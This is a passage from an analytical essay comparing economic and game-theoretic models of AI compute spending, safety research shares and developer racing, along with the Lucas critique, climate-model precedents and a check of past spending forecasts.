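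Low productivity in safety research also weakens the case for slowing down. Below about a sixth of the fitted value, a percentage point of compute taken from capability research reduces hazard less than one taken from customers, because the extra months at each dangerous level add more hazard than safety researchers' findings in those months remove. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing development would only prolong the danger. In the companion paper, Gan tests shares of 7.7 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety, which delay the developer by a year. If safety research is useless, these shares raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

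Gan finds that a regulator who must fix the shares before learning how productive safety research is does almost as well as one who knows. Across the cases without effects on capability, the difference is at most 0.28 percentage points of risk. The best split within the budget hardly changes with productivity, but the remaining risk changes enormously, so the uncertainty is more serious than the small difference might suggest. It matters less for dividing a fixed budget than for deciding how large the budget should be, or whether to continue development at all.

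The reassuring result in the last row of the table depends on Gan's assumption that a chip used for safety advances capability a fifth as much as a chip used for capability research. At that ratio, the larger safety share speeds up capability by only about 2 percent, so the risk hardly changes. The AI Futures Project uses the same ratio when it counts 25 percent for safety as another 5 percent for capability, but neither source derives it from data.

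A regulator who knew about the side effect could give safety more compute without exceeding the limit, because customers would get improved models sooner, which would make up for some of the service they lost. Gan estimates that the risk is 5.4 percentage points higher under the fixed share than it would be with such a regulator.

A developer with its own aims that had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety would have good reason to choose the safety projects that most improved its products. Much more than a fifth of the safety effort might then go towards capability. Gan's model can't represent this because its developer makes no choices.

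The return may also change during the takeoff period. The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late, when more capable AI can help with the research, whereas Gan's main results favour early effort. The companion paper tests the timing of a 12-month pause in which the compute for capability research goes to safety. If knowledge keeps its value, the best time to pause is the very beginning, whether productivity stays constant or triples over the period. With constant productivity, the probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 15 percent. If productivity triples and half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by the end, the best time is just after month 9, but waiting until then reduces the risk only from 30 to 27 percent. The disagreement about timing therefore depends partly on whether methods that work on today's models will still work on much stronger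 ones.

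## Safety and speed when developers compete

Without a regulator, each developer sets its own safety effort, and its best choice depends on what its rivals do. An equilibrium model lets the modeller calculate safety effort instead of assuming it, but the modeller must still assume what winning is worth and how rivals respond.

### A race between two teams

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of this kind in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate and extend it. Each team has a capability, c, which is how fast it could build very powerful AI if it took no precautions. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so

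score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team does, and nothing if there is a disaster. The number e, which Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity, measures how bad losing is compared with disaster. If e is 1, a team would as soon see a disaster as a rival's victory.

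Suppose the leading team has a capability of 0.4 and the laggard 0.2, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the laggard can win with any level below 0.4. Winning is then worth almost 0.4 to the laggard, and losing is worth 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, so it overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the laggard has to go below 0.2 to win. Losing is worth 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, so the laggard gains nothing by overtaking. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, the highest level at which the laggard stays behind, and the probability of disaster is 60 percent.

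In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The leader in the example would choose 0.2 if its lead were halved, or 0.8 if enmity were halved instead.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also vary what the teams know. The next table shows the solutions to the two-team game when each team's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 0.5 and enmity is still 0.5.

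| What each team knows | Average probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 50 percent |
| Only its own capability | 78 percent |
| Both capabilities | 67 percent |

A team that knows nothing about its position may already be ahead, in which case cutting safety only adds danger. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting safety, which pushes slightly stronger teams to cut theirs too. When two teams know each other's capabilities, one with a long lead can be careful and still win, but two nearly equal teams take very little care. With five teams instead of two, the average risk when all capabilities are public rises from 67 to 83 percent, because the two strongest teams are usually closer in capability.

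Bova and colleagues use the model to study a windfall clause, a promise by developers to donate part of extremely large profits. If the winner gives away half its prize, and developers value the donated half at 80 percent of what it would be worth to them if they kept it, effective enmity in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.28. The leader's safety level then rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The promise works only if developers expect the winner to honor it, and a company with enormous profits might be able to obstruct the courts.

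The model doesn't include a budget. Capability is given, and every team loses the same amount of speed for each unit of safety, so the model can't show what happens when chips get cheaper.

### Buying both safety and performance

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers decide how much compute to buy and how to split it between performance and safety. For each developer,

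performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety odds = A × (compute for safety)^α / performance^θ

Safety odds of 4 mean that the developer is four times as likely to avoid causing a disaster as to cause one, so it has an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. The exponents α and β measure how much extra compute helps safety and performance, and θ measures how much harder a stronger system is to make safe. A and B are the developer's productivity at safety work and performance work. Its chance of winning a fixed prize equals its share of all developers' total performance. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, which destroys the prize and makes each developer lose a further amount, d.

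Suppose two identical developers compete and the price of compute falls to a quarter. At any given safety odds, the amount of money each should spend on performance and on safety doesn't depend on the price. Both therefore start by buying four times as much compute for each purpose, which multiplies their safety odds by

4^(α − θβ)

If α and β are both 0.5 and each developer starts with odds of 4, the results are as follows.

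| θ | New safety odds | Probability that neither causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7 | Rises from 64 to 72 percent |
| 1 | 4 | Stays at 64 percent |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | Falls from 64 to 55 percent |

The developers then adjust their spending to the new odds, but this doesn't reverse the direction in the cases that Jensen and colleagues solved. Cheaper compute makes identical rivals safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if it is above. (The paper's introduction words the condition the other way round, but its equations and graphs support this version.)

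Nobody knows which side of the line AI is on. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that as a language model gets bigger, its helpfulness and harmlessness improve at similar rates. That is weak evidence about much stronger systems, whose dangers may be harder for researchers to detect.

A government could also give cheap compute to only one developer, and the model helps to explain which one should get it. If a developer has a chance q of winning, the developer's gain from a small percentage improvement in performance is proportional to q × (1 − q), which is largest when two rivals are level. The developer's gain from avoiding a disaster is proportional to q + d, which rises with q because a developer that is more likely to win would lose more in a disaster.

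Suppose the leader's chance of winning, q, is 60 percent and d is 0.5. A subsidy that raises q to 80 percent cuts q × (1 − q) from 0.24 to 0.16, so both developers feel less pressure to improve performance. Helping the laggard draw level instead raises q × (1 − q) to 0.25. But the subsidy to the leader also reduces the laggard's stake in avoiding disaster from 0.9 to 0.7, so the laggard takes less care.

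Relieving the pressure matters more when θ is high, because better performance then does more damage to safety, and subsidising the more productive developer (the leader) is better than subsidising the laggard. When θ is low, both developers would invest in safety anyway. The main danger is then that the laggard cuts corners because it is behind, so subsidising the laggard is better. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, the laggard's carelessness matters less, and subsidising the leader is better for any θ above −1.

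A subsidy may not improve safety even if it goes to the right developer. In an example where one developer is twice as productive and the subsidy halves the price of compute, the safest policy at high θ is to subsidise nobody. A very large subsidy, however, leaves rivals with almost no chance, so the favoured developer can spend freely on safety and the probability of disaster approaches zero. This result assumes that the prize has a fixed size. A developer that also valued better performance for its own sake would keep pursuing it even without a serious rival.

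Subsidising the more cautious developer, the one that considers disasters more harmful, can also backfire, because its reckless rival may cut safety further to keep up. Under many settings it is safer to subsidise the reckless developer, because that relieves the pressure on it, and the cautious developer gives up less safety to keep up than the reckless one would.

Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the game for many sets of numbers, but they have no general proof. The model also has a single round, so a developer never responds to what its rival has done.

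### The number of developers

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model firms that each split limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence, and safety lowers the chance of catastrophe once somebody builds it. When more firms share the same total resources, each firm puts a larger fraction into speed, so the technology arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

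Below a critical number of firms, each expects to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence. Above that number, each expects to lose, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

The effect of extra resources per firm reverses at the same number of firms. Below that number, extra resources lower the risk of catastrophe because developers can spend more on safety as well as speed, while above it they raise the risk. In the compute-buying model, the effect depends instead on how performance and safety respond to compute. A government that wants to restrict chips for safety reasons would therefore need to know about both the technology and the market.

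Dziuda recommends limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In the model, a cautious public project would also help, because private firms would slow down in response. A private firm that could credibly commit to more safety would also slow its rivals, and all the firms could end up better off.

### Racing, or keeping pace with safety

Real developers can observe their rivals and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two developers choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Meanwhile, a safety limit rises at a constant rate g, measured as a fraction of full speed. As long as neither developer's capability is above the limit, there is no danger. Once one of them passes it, both face a hazard of a disaster that would end all their profits. Each developer earns

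profit = e^(a × own capability − b × rival's capability)

where a is larger than b, so profits grow when both advance together.

When both developers are exactly at the safety limit, profits grow at the rate a − b if they race and g × (a − b) if they keep pace with the limit. Racing adds (1 − g) × (a − b) to growth but exposes them to a hazard λ. Both are better off keeping pace if λ exceeds that gain.

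A developer that slows down while its rival races loses more. The rival's progress reduces the developer's profits whether or not the developer slows down, so by slowing down it gives up (1 − g) × a of growth. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if λ exceeds this larger amount.

With a = 2, b = 1 and a safety limit that rises at half of full speed, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard above the safety limit | Equilibrium |
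|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both race |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Both race, or both keep pace with safety |
| Above 1 | Both keep pace, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium |

The hazard usually rises as capability moves further beyond the limit. λ then stands for the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in the middle range, with λ at 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. From a level start, keeping pace is worth 0.40 to each developer per unit of its initial profit and racing is worth 0.34, so both would prefer to keep pace. A developer that is slightly ahead can slow until the other catches up. If the other then slows too, they stay safe permanently. If the other keeps racing, the leader has given up its advantage for a short period of safety and ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start, so racing is the best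 response to a rival that always races.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do, which the model doesn't determine. Faster safety progress and greater patience both make keeping pace easier to sustain. But when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the limit, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the developers can.

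Secrecy makes restraint harder because developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may notice a broken agreement only after a delay. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, the agreement holds only if a secret lead would raise the later profits of the developer that breaks it by no more than about 36 percent above what they would be with a level rival. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which would shorten the delay. Evaluators would not change this result if the hazard is low, because neither developer wants to keep pace, or if it is high, because both do even with long delays.

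Knowledge of a rival's progress helps when a developer can respond to it, because the threat to start racing again holds the agreement together. Such knowledge can be dangerous in the race between two teams, where each team makes one choice and then can't punish its rival.

The developers in this model don't pay for safety research. The safety limit rises at the same rate whatever they do, so the model explains their speed but not how much of their budget goes to safety.

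### Three developers in a takeoff

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition to the takeoff model in which a regulator divided one developer's compute. Three developers now each choose a constant share of their compute for capability research. Safety's share stays at 5 percent, customers get the rest, and compute grows as before. If any developer causes a catastrophe, all three lose what they have at stake.

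The developers compete for a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value at the end of the period. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. With Gan's value of 0.075 for κ, a developer one year ahead of both its rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

The equilibrium depends on how much one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard, which Gan calls the value of a month. A racing developer slows down only if this value reaches

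N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, r is the discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, and π is the prize's share of total value. The required reduction of 8.3 percent has three components.

| Reason to accept the hazard | Percent a month |
|---|---|
| Money arrives sooner | 0.25 |
| Each developer ignores its rivals' losses | 0.50 |
| Each developer wants to get ahead of the others | 7.5 |

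If a common rule set the same research share for all three developers to maximise their combined payoff, every developer's losses would count. Getting ahead would carry no weight, because one of them wins the prize in any case. The industry would then accept another month of delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent.

| Arrangement | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
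|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Two developers race | 11 percent | 28 months | 53 percent |
| Four or five developers race | 95 percent | 15 months | 81 percent |
| Three developers, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7 percent | 30 months | 47 percent |
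| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 5.8 percent |

Total compute grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, so even the last research share, 0.06 percent, eventually provides a lot of compute for research. The result relies on companies continuing to double their compute for nearly six years while using hardly any of it for research. It also leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better AI. Under Gan's assumptions, 69 months would therefore suit the three developers, but society might well prefer a shorter period.

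One developer can't achieve much of this by itself. If it cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of the improvement that the common rule brings. If it cuts its share to 10 percent instead, it achieves 30 percent of the improvement that a 10 percent limit on all three would bring.

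When one developer slows down slightly, its rivals don't always do the same. In Gan's model, they slow down if the prize is large compared with the value of their existing business, and speed up if it is small. With three developers, the response changes direction when the prize is worth three times each developer's existing business, which is exactly the ratio Gan assumes. The more optimistic finding by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, that commitment by one firm slows the others, therefore depends on the prize and how firms compete for it.

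Requiring more safety research doesn't remove the reason to race either. If each of the three developers has to give safety 25 percent of its compute, they all raise capability research to the remaining 75 percent, leaving no compute for customers. The probability of catastrophe still falls, to 53.6 percent, but it would be 4.1 percent if they also followed a common rule on research. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed.

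If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would have no reason to race and would slow to the pace set by their common rule. In practice, companies would keep some findings private or publish them late, and foreign rivals could use whatever the companies published.

### What the fit assumes

The 18 months and the 50 percent share are still inputs. Gan chose κ, the strength of competition, so that racing developers would put half their compute into research. At that share, the value of a month is 8.3 percent. Discounting and ignored losses account for 0.75 percent, and by fitting κ this way, Gan attributes the rest to the prize. If developers spend heavily on research because they underestimate the danger or want to see the technology exist, the model counts those motives as competition.

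The result that competition explains most of the risk also depends on the order in which a modeller removes the causes. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If developers already take their rivals' losses into account, removing the prize closes only 39 percent of the gap. Neither figure alone measures competition's share, because the prize and the disregard for rivals' losses strengthen each other's effect.

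If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes a 50 percent research share an equilibrium. Fitting the same danger into fewer months makes each month spent with dangerous models worse, and getting through those months quickly avoids more exposure. In a nine-month takeoff, the value of a month peaks when research gets 16 percent of compute and falls at higher shares. A developer whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better with a share close to zero or with the maximum of 95 percent. This is a serious limitation, because the medians in the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months.

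If Gan keeps κ at 0.075 instead of refitting it, developers race at 95 percent in a takeoff of 9 or 12 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 77 to 79 percent. Competition still matters in those cases, but the model no longer reproduces the behaviour it was meant to explain.

The fit also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. Median estimates in surveys of researchers are lower, at 5 to 10 percent, though they aren't specifically about a fast takeoff. With a risk that low, discounting and ignored losses would lead developers to exceed a 50 percent research share even without a prize. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent, the fit works, and the common rule reduces the risk to 3.8 percent. Coordination could then reduce the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

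### Reasons to hold back anyway

Safety can help a developer win. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they performed well but crashed often. If AI customers care as much about safety, θ is low or even negative, and competition does much less damage to safety. Companies that buy coding agents do want them to follow instructions. But customers can judge only the failures they see, and they have little reason to pay extra to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. Competition for customers should therefore produce more work on reliability than on dangers that appear only in much stronger models.

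Gan's model leaves out the revenue that developers now earn from serving customers. A racing developer in the model loses nothing by taking chips from customers, so the model probably overstates how far a real developer would go. With four or five developers, the 95 percent research share would leave no compute for customers. But revenue can also encourage racing if customers quickly switch to whichever company has the best AI model.

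Reputation gives a company a further reason to be careful, because an accident could drive away customers, staff and investors. Developers paused training after safety incidents in 2026 without waiting for their rivals to stop, but those pauses were short and followed visible failures. Reputation is a weaker deterrent against a catastrophe that destroys the whole industry, because the careful companies lose as much as the one responsible.

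Liability could reduce risk by making developers pay for harm to others. In Gan's model, if each developer counted its rivals' losses as its own but still competed for the prize, it would reduce its research share from 50 to 3.1 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent. Courts would struggle to achieve this because, after a catastrophe, the company might not exist or might be unable to pay. A law would therefore have to require insurance or payments in advance, based on a risk that nobody can measure well. Liability should work better for smaller accidents that leave a solvent company to sue.

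Developers may also fear the catastrophe themselves. In *Racing to the precipice*, a team gets nothing after a disaster, yet the leader in the example still accepts a 60 percent risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on when developers deploy, because the danger appears in every developer's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines timing. Suppose the first deployment has a 30 percent chance of ruining everyone, whoever makes it. A developer that expects its rival to deploy tomorrow faces the same 30 percent risk if it waits, and it also loses the prize.

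The cancellation holds only if waiting doesn't make anyone safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, waiting gives safety time to catch up and may lead the rival to wait too, so a high enough hazard stops the race. The developers in the model care only about lost profits. If they also cared about harm to the public, they would develop no faster than safety allows in more cases.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about states, challenges the idea that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. It argues that racing increases the danger, that winning may be worth less than racers think, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. The first two points can change a developer's best choice even against a rival that is certain to race. Suppose the developer's business is worth 60 if there is no catastrophe and nothing if there is, and the chance of catastrophe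 is 40 percent if it joins the race and 25 percent if it doesn't. If joining also gives it an even chance of a prize worth 100, the expected value of joining is 0.6 × (60 + 50), or 66, compared with 0.75 × 60, or 45, for staying out. If the prize is worth only 20, the expected value of joining falls to 42, and the developer does better by staying out.

Company leaders' public statements don't show which description is right. After Dario Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed support. Developers in the middle range of the pacing game would do the same, because each would slow down if it expected the others to. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may also want common rules simply because they relieve pressure on them. Under either explanation, firms would publicly support a slowdown while continuing to spend on speed.

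### Games with human players

Equilibrium models assume that developers calculate their best responses correctly. In simulation games, people make the decisions instead. Intelligence Rising is a role-play exercise in which teams represent AI companies and governments and guide the development of AI over several rounds. In 2024, facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years reported that races between teams tended to be destabilising. They also reported that international agreements came up repeatedly but players struggled to make them robust, and that unexpected crises could dramatically change a game.

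The games include negotiation, misunderstanding and mistrust, which the equations mostly leave out. Players can invent an agreement that no modeller had listed as an option, or break one because they misread a rival's move. This makes the games useful for finding ways a plan to slow down might fail.

Role-playing games are poor evidence of how often cooperation between AI developers would fail. The designers decide how powerful and dangerous AI becomes in the game, so players who race into a catastrophe may be responding sensibly to the rules. Participants don't risk their own company or answer to its investors, and people who volunteer for a day-long exercise may think about AI differently from a chief executive. The facilitators' account of the games also has no comparison group. To measure how competition affects safety spending, researchers would have to run the same scenario many times,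 randomly assign players to games with two or five companies, and record how each team divided its budget.

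## How the treatment changes the results

To find out how much the treatment of spending affects a model's forecasts, a modeller has to change only that treatment. Comparing forecasts from different models of AI development doesn't show this, because the models differ in many ways at once.

### Two models with the same past

A hypothetical developer used 10, 20, 40 and 80 units of compute in four successive years, when a unit cost 1 dollar. Two simple models reproduce this history exactly. In the fixed-budget model, the modeller sets spending in advance at 10, 20, 40 and 80 dollars. In the reinvestment model, the developer starts with 10 dollars, and each unit of compute earns 2 dollars, which the developer spends on compute the following year.

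Now suppose that compute costs 1.50 dollars a unit from the first year.

| Units of compute | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original price, either model | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Higher price, fixed budget | 6.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 53.3 |
| Higher price, reinvestment | 6.7 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 15.8 |

With a fixed budget, the developer gets two thirds of its original compute every year. With reinvestment, it also gets two thirds in the first year, but it then earns less, so it has a smaller budget to spend at the higher price. This loss compounds, and by the tenth year the developer gets less than 2 percent of the compute it would have had that year on the original path.

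A brief price rise also affects the developers differently. If the price returns to 1 dollar after the first year, the fixed-budget developer has 80 units in the fourth year, the same as if the price had never risen, while the reinvestment developer has 53.3.

Both models fit the past perfectly, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them, because the price of chips never changed. Knowing that developers reinvest their revenue isn't enough to predict the result either, because they may charge customers more if all of them pay more for chips. If revenue rises from 2 to 3 dollars a unit, the reinvestment model gives 53.3 units in the fourth year, the same as the fixed-budget model. If customers respond to higher prices by buying less, the result falls between 53.3 units and what the reinvestment model gives when revenue stays at 2 dollars.

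Real chip prices have mostly fallen while revenue grew and algorithms improved, which makes the effect of price hard to isolate. A better test would be a price rise unrelated to demand for AI, such as one caused by an accident at a chip factory.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a model's success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can predict the effects of a new policy. The equations in a forecasting model summarise decisions that people made under the old policy. A new policy changes people's expectations and so their decisions, which means the old equations may no longer hold. Forecasters can still make accurate short-term forecasts by re-estimating their equations and correcting for recent errors.

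One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. The standard estimate of its effect treated the credit as permanent, but governments often used such credits to stimulate investment briefly. If a credit is typically absent for five years and then available for one, companies have a strong reason to buy while it lasts. With a 14 percent cost of capital and 15 percent depreciation, Lucas calculated that when such a credit took effect, the amount of equipment that companies wanted to own would rise by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. In an extreme case, where the credit comes often but never lasts, the ratio was about 7. He assumed that companies adjust fully within a year and thought a more realistic delay would probably make the ratio somewhat smaller.

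Expectations would matter in the same way for a tax on AI chips. Take a developer that needs a 15 percent return and whose chips lose a quarter of their value each year, the figures Wachter and Wachter use for AI investment. Having a chip this year instead of waiting until next year costs

price now − (0.75/1.15) × price next year

because three quarters of the chip remains and saves the developer from buying that much later. The table applies this to a 50 percent tax.

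| When the tax applies | Cost of having a chip this year, as a share of its untaxed price |
|---|---|
| Never | 35 percent |
| Permanently | 52 percent |
| This year only | 85 percent |
| From next year | 2 percent |

A one-year tax raises the cost almost three times as much as a permanent one, so developers would postpone their purchases. If the government announces the tax a year ahead, they would try to stockpile chips, though suppliers might not have enough. A modeller relying on estimates of how developers respond to permanent price changes would badly mispredict both responses.

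Lucas thought economists could forecast the effects of policy rules that people understand in advance, but not of a series of improvised decisions. He also warned that the effects of a new policy are hard to assess because nobody knows how companies expect it to develop. The effects of a tax on large training runs would be hard to assess for the same reason.

The critique's practical importance is an empirical question. Keynesian economists, for example, doubted that shifts of this kind explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s.

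### A precedent from climate economics

Climate economists have compared fixed and responsive rates of technological progress within the same model. DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate, weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. Technology in DICE improves at a preset rate. In *ENTICE*, David Popp (2004) modified the model so that a carbon tax also increases energy research. He found that ignoring this response overstates the welfare cost of the best carbon tax by 9.4 percent.

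The response had little effect on emissions or temperature. Most of the gain came from making it cheaper to meet the policy's aims. The gain also depended on where the additional research came from. If energy companies hire scientists who would otherwise have done useful work elsewhere, society loses that work. Popp found that this crowding out and market failures in research limited the gain most, and that different assumptions about them explained much of the disagreement among similar models.

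The method applies to AI better than the 9.4 percent figure does. Energy research is one of many influences on the cost of climate policy, whereas research and compute largely determine AI progress, and each can increase the other. Leaving out the response could therefore have a much larger effect in a model of AI.

In the climate model, induced research helps the policy, but in AI it could help or hinder it. A limit on AI chips would make algorithms that need fewer chips more valuable, so developers might put more effort into finding them and partly defeat the limit. But they would also have fewer chips for the experiments that lead to such algorithms. Crowding out applies here too, since a developer that expands one kind of research may have to take scarce researchers from another, including safety.

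Popp (2006), in *ENTICE-BR*, added an alternative energy technology to the model and found that this raised welfare more than letting research respond to policy. An AI model may likewise go wrong because it leaves out an option, such as renting chips in a country without the tax, and adjusting the spending equation would not correct that. Popp also stressed that the results depend on a carefully built baseline, the run of the model with no policy, because the alternative technology would raise welfare even without a climate policy.

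### How spending projections have turned out

Several of the AI models have been around long enough for a rough check against actual spending.

| Projection | Year | Projected | Actual or latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra: cost of the largest training run | 2025 | 1 billion dollars | Perhaps up to 1 billion |
| Full Takeoff Model: world spending on AI chips, compared with 2022 | 2025 | 2 times | About 2.5 times, using technology firms' capital spending |
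| *GATE*: all investment in AI | 2025 | 20 to 25 trillion dollars | About 0.5 trillion |
| *AI 2027*: leading developer's costs, compared with 2025 | 2026 | About 3 times | 3 times for OpenAI's compute, as planned |

The actual figure to compare with Cotra's projection is inferred from OpenAI's spending. OpenAI plans to spend 50 billion dollars on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 total, which was therefore about 17 billion. If half to two thirds of that went to research and training, and a tenth of this share to final training runs, as Epoch AI estimated for 2024, all of OpenAI's final runs together cost 0.8 to 1.1 billion dollars. The largest single run cost less than that. This is an impressive result for a projection made in 2020.

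Davidson expected a doubling every three years after investors "wake up", and the table applies this rate from 2022 for the Full Takeoff Model. The five largest American technology firms raised their capital spending from 155 billion dollars in 2022 to 381 billion in 2025. The gap is likely to be wider by the end of 2026, when the model's rate gives 2.5 times the 2022 level and the firms' spending is likely to be nearly 5 times that level. Their spending on AI chips alone has probably grown faster than their total capital spending.

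*AI 2027* has had the easiest test, because it came out only a year before the year in question and growth continued at much the same pace. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts recent growth in compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic, which spent only 433 million dollars on compute in 2023.

The scenario's forecast that the leading developer's compute grows 3.4-fold a year is harder to judge. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity grows 2.5-fold a year. This would match the scenario's forecast if compute per watt also rose about 35 percent a year, but OpenAI still has to build the data centres.

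*GATE*'s figure is by far the furthest from actual spending, which is unsurprising because it is what a planner would spend for the whole world's benefit. Readers can't use the table to rank the four treatments, because the projections cover different quantities and time horizons.

Accurate spending projections haven't guaranteed accurate dates for advanced AI. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, draws on John Crox's comparison of Davidson's model with data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson both came fairly close on companies' willingness to spend and on the price of compute, but they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

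Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two forecasters assumed that algorithmic efficiency would rise by about 30 percent a year, but it actually tripled each year. This explains a factor of 2.3 in the annual growth rate. Physical compute explains the remaining factor of 1.3, probably because both forecasters ignored the growing length of training runs. The 30 percent figure fits Cotra better than Davidson, who wrote in 2023 that algorithmic efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

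Cotra acknowledged spending less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model. Her estimate came mostly from one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for more general AI.

In these forecasts, changing the model's inputs moved the date slightly more than changing its structure. With the same assumptions about how much compute advanced AI requires, Davidson got a median date of 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 from Cotra's framework. When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, the date moved another thirteen years earlier, to 2030. A modeller could therefore spend months improving a spending equation and still get a date that is far off because of one poor estimate of algorithmic progress.

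### What each model can answer

| Model | Set from outside | Determined in the model | Questions it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | Compute, staff, division of compute | Algorithmic progress, automation | When would milestones arrive on a given compute path? |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Total compute | Algorithmic progress, time horizon | How much delay would slower compute growth cause? |
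| *AI 2027* | Compute path, safety decision in each branch | Pace of AI research | What might follow from each decision? |
| Full Takeoff Model | Staff path before automation, wake-up threshold, growth rates | Date of the investment surge, automation, GDP | How do investment and automation reinforce each other? |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Human labour, share of revenue reinvested | Compute, algorithmic progress | When would progress accelerate? |
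| *GATE* | Preferences, technology, adjustment costs | All investment, division of compute | What would a planner spend, and what would raise or lower it? |
| Wachter and Wachter | Investment data, required return | Expected productivity | What do investors seem to believe? |
| Gan, one developer | Total compute, limits on delay and lost service | Division of compute | Which use should give up compute for safety? |
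| Jensen and colleagues | Prize, price of compute | Spending on performance and safety | Would cheaper compute or a subsidy improve safety? |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Rate of safety progress, hazard | Each developer's speed | When can rivals sustain a slowdown? |
| Gan, three developers | Total compute, prize, safety share | Share for capability research | What would a common limit on research achieve? |

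None of these models lets each competing developer choose compute, staff and safety effort together. A modeller interested in all three has to combine results from several models and check that their assumptions are consistent.

### Forecasts over one year and over ten

The treatment hardly affects a forecast of the next year or so. In the two-model example, both developers have 6.7 units in the first year after the price rise, and the results differ only from the second year. Real developers take even longer to respond because they order compute so far ahead, so a fixed path based on signed contracts is a sensible choice for a forecast this short.

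The assumed growth rate of spending matters a lot over ten years. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that the cost of training runs roughly tripled each year from 2009 to 2022, and projected that trend towards 233 billion dollars, which was 1 percent of American GDP in 2021. Starting from Cotra's 1 billion dollars in 2025, spending would reach that level in about five years on the historical trend. It would take nearly sixteen years under her assumption that spending doubles every two years. Both paths start from the same 2025 figure, so the accuracy of that figure is little help in judging which path is better for 2035.

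A spending rule or an optimiser can make the slowdown depend on revenue or expected returns instead of a preset date, but it also lets small errors compound. If each unit of compute in the reinvestment model earned 2.2 dollars instead of 2, compute in the tenth year would be more than twice as high.

A model can be far off on spending without being equally far off on dates. The AI Futures Project reports that *GATE*, with its median parameters, predicts human-level AI in 2034, not far from the early 2030s. Yet its planner spends about 50 times as much as the real world did in 2025. Adjustment costs take up much of that money, so it buys far less additional compute than the total suggests. A forecaster who needs only a date can therefore tolerate a spending error that would seriously mislead an investor.

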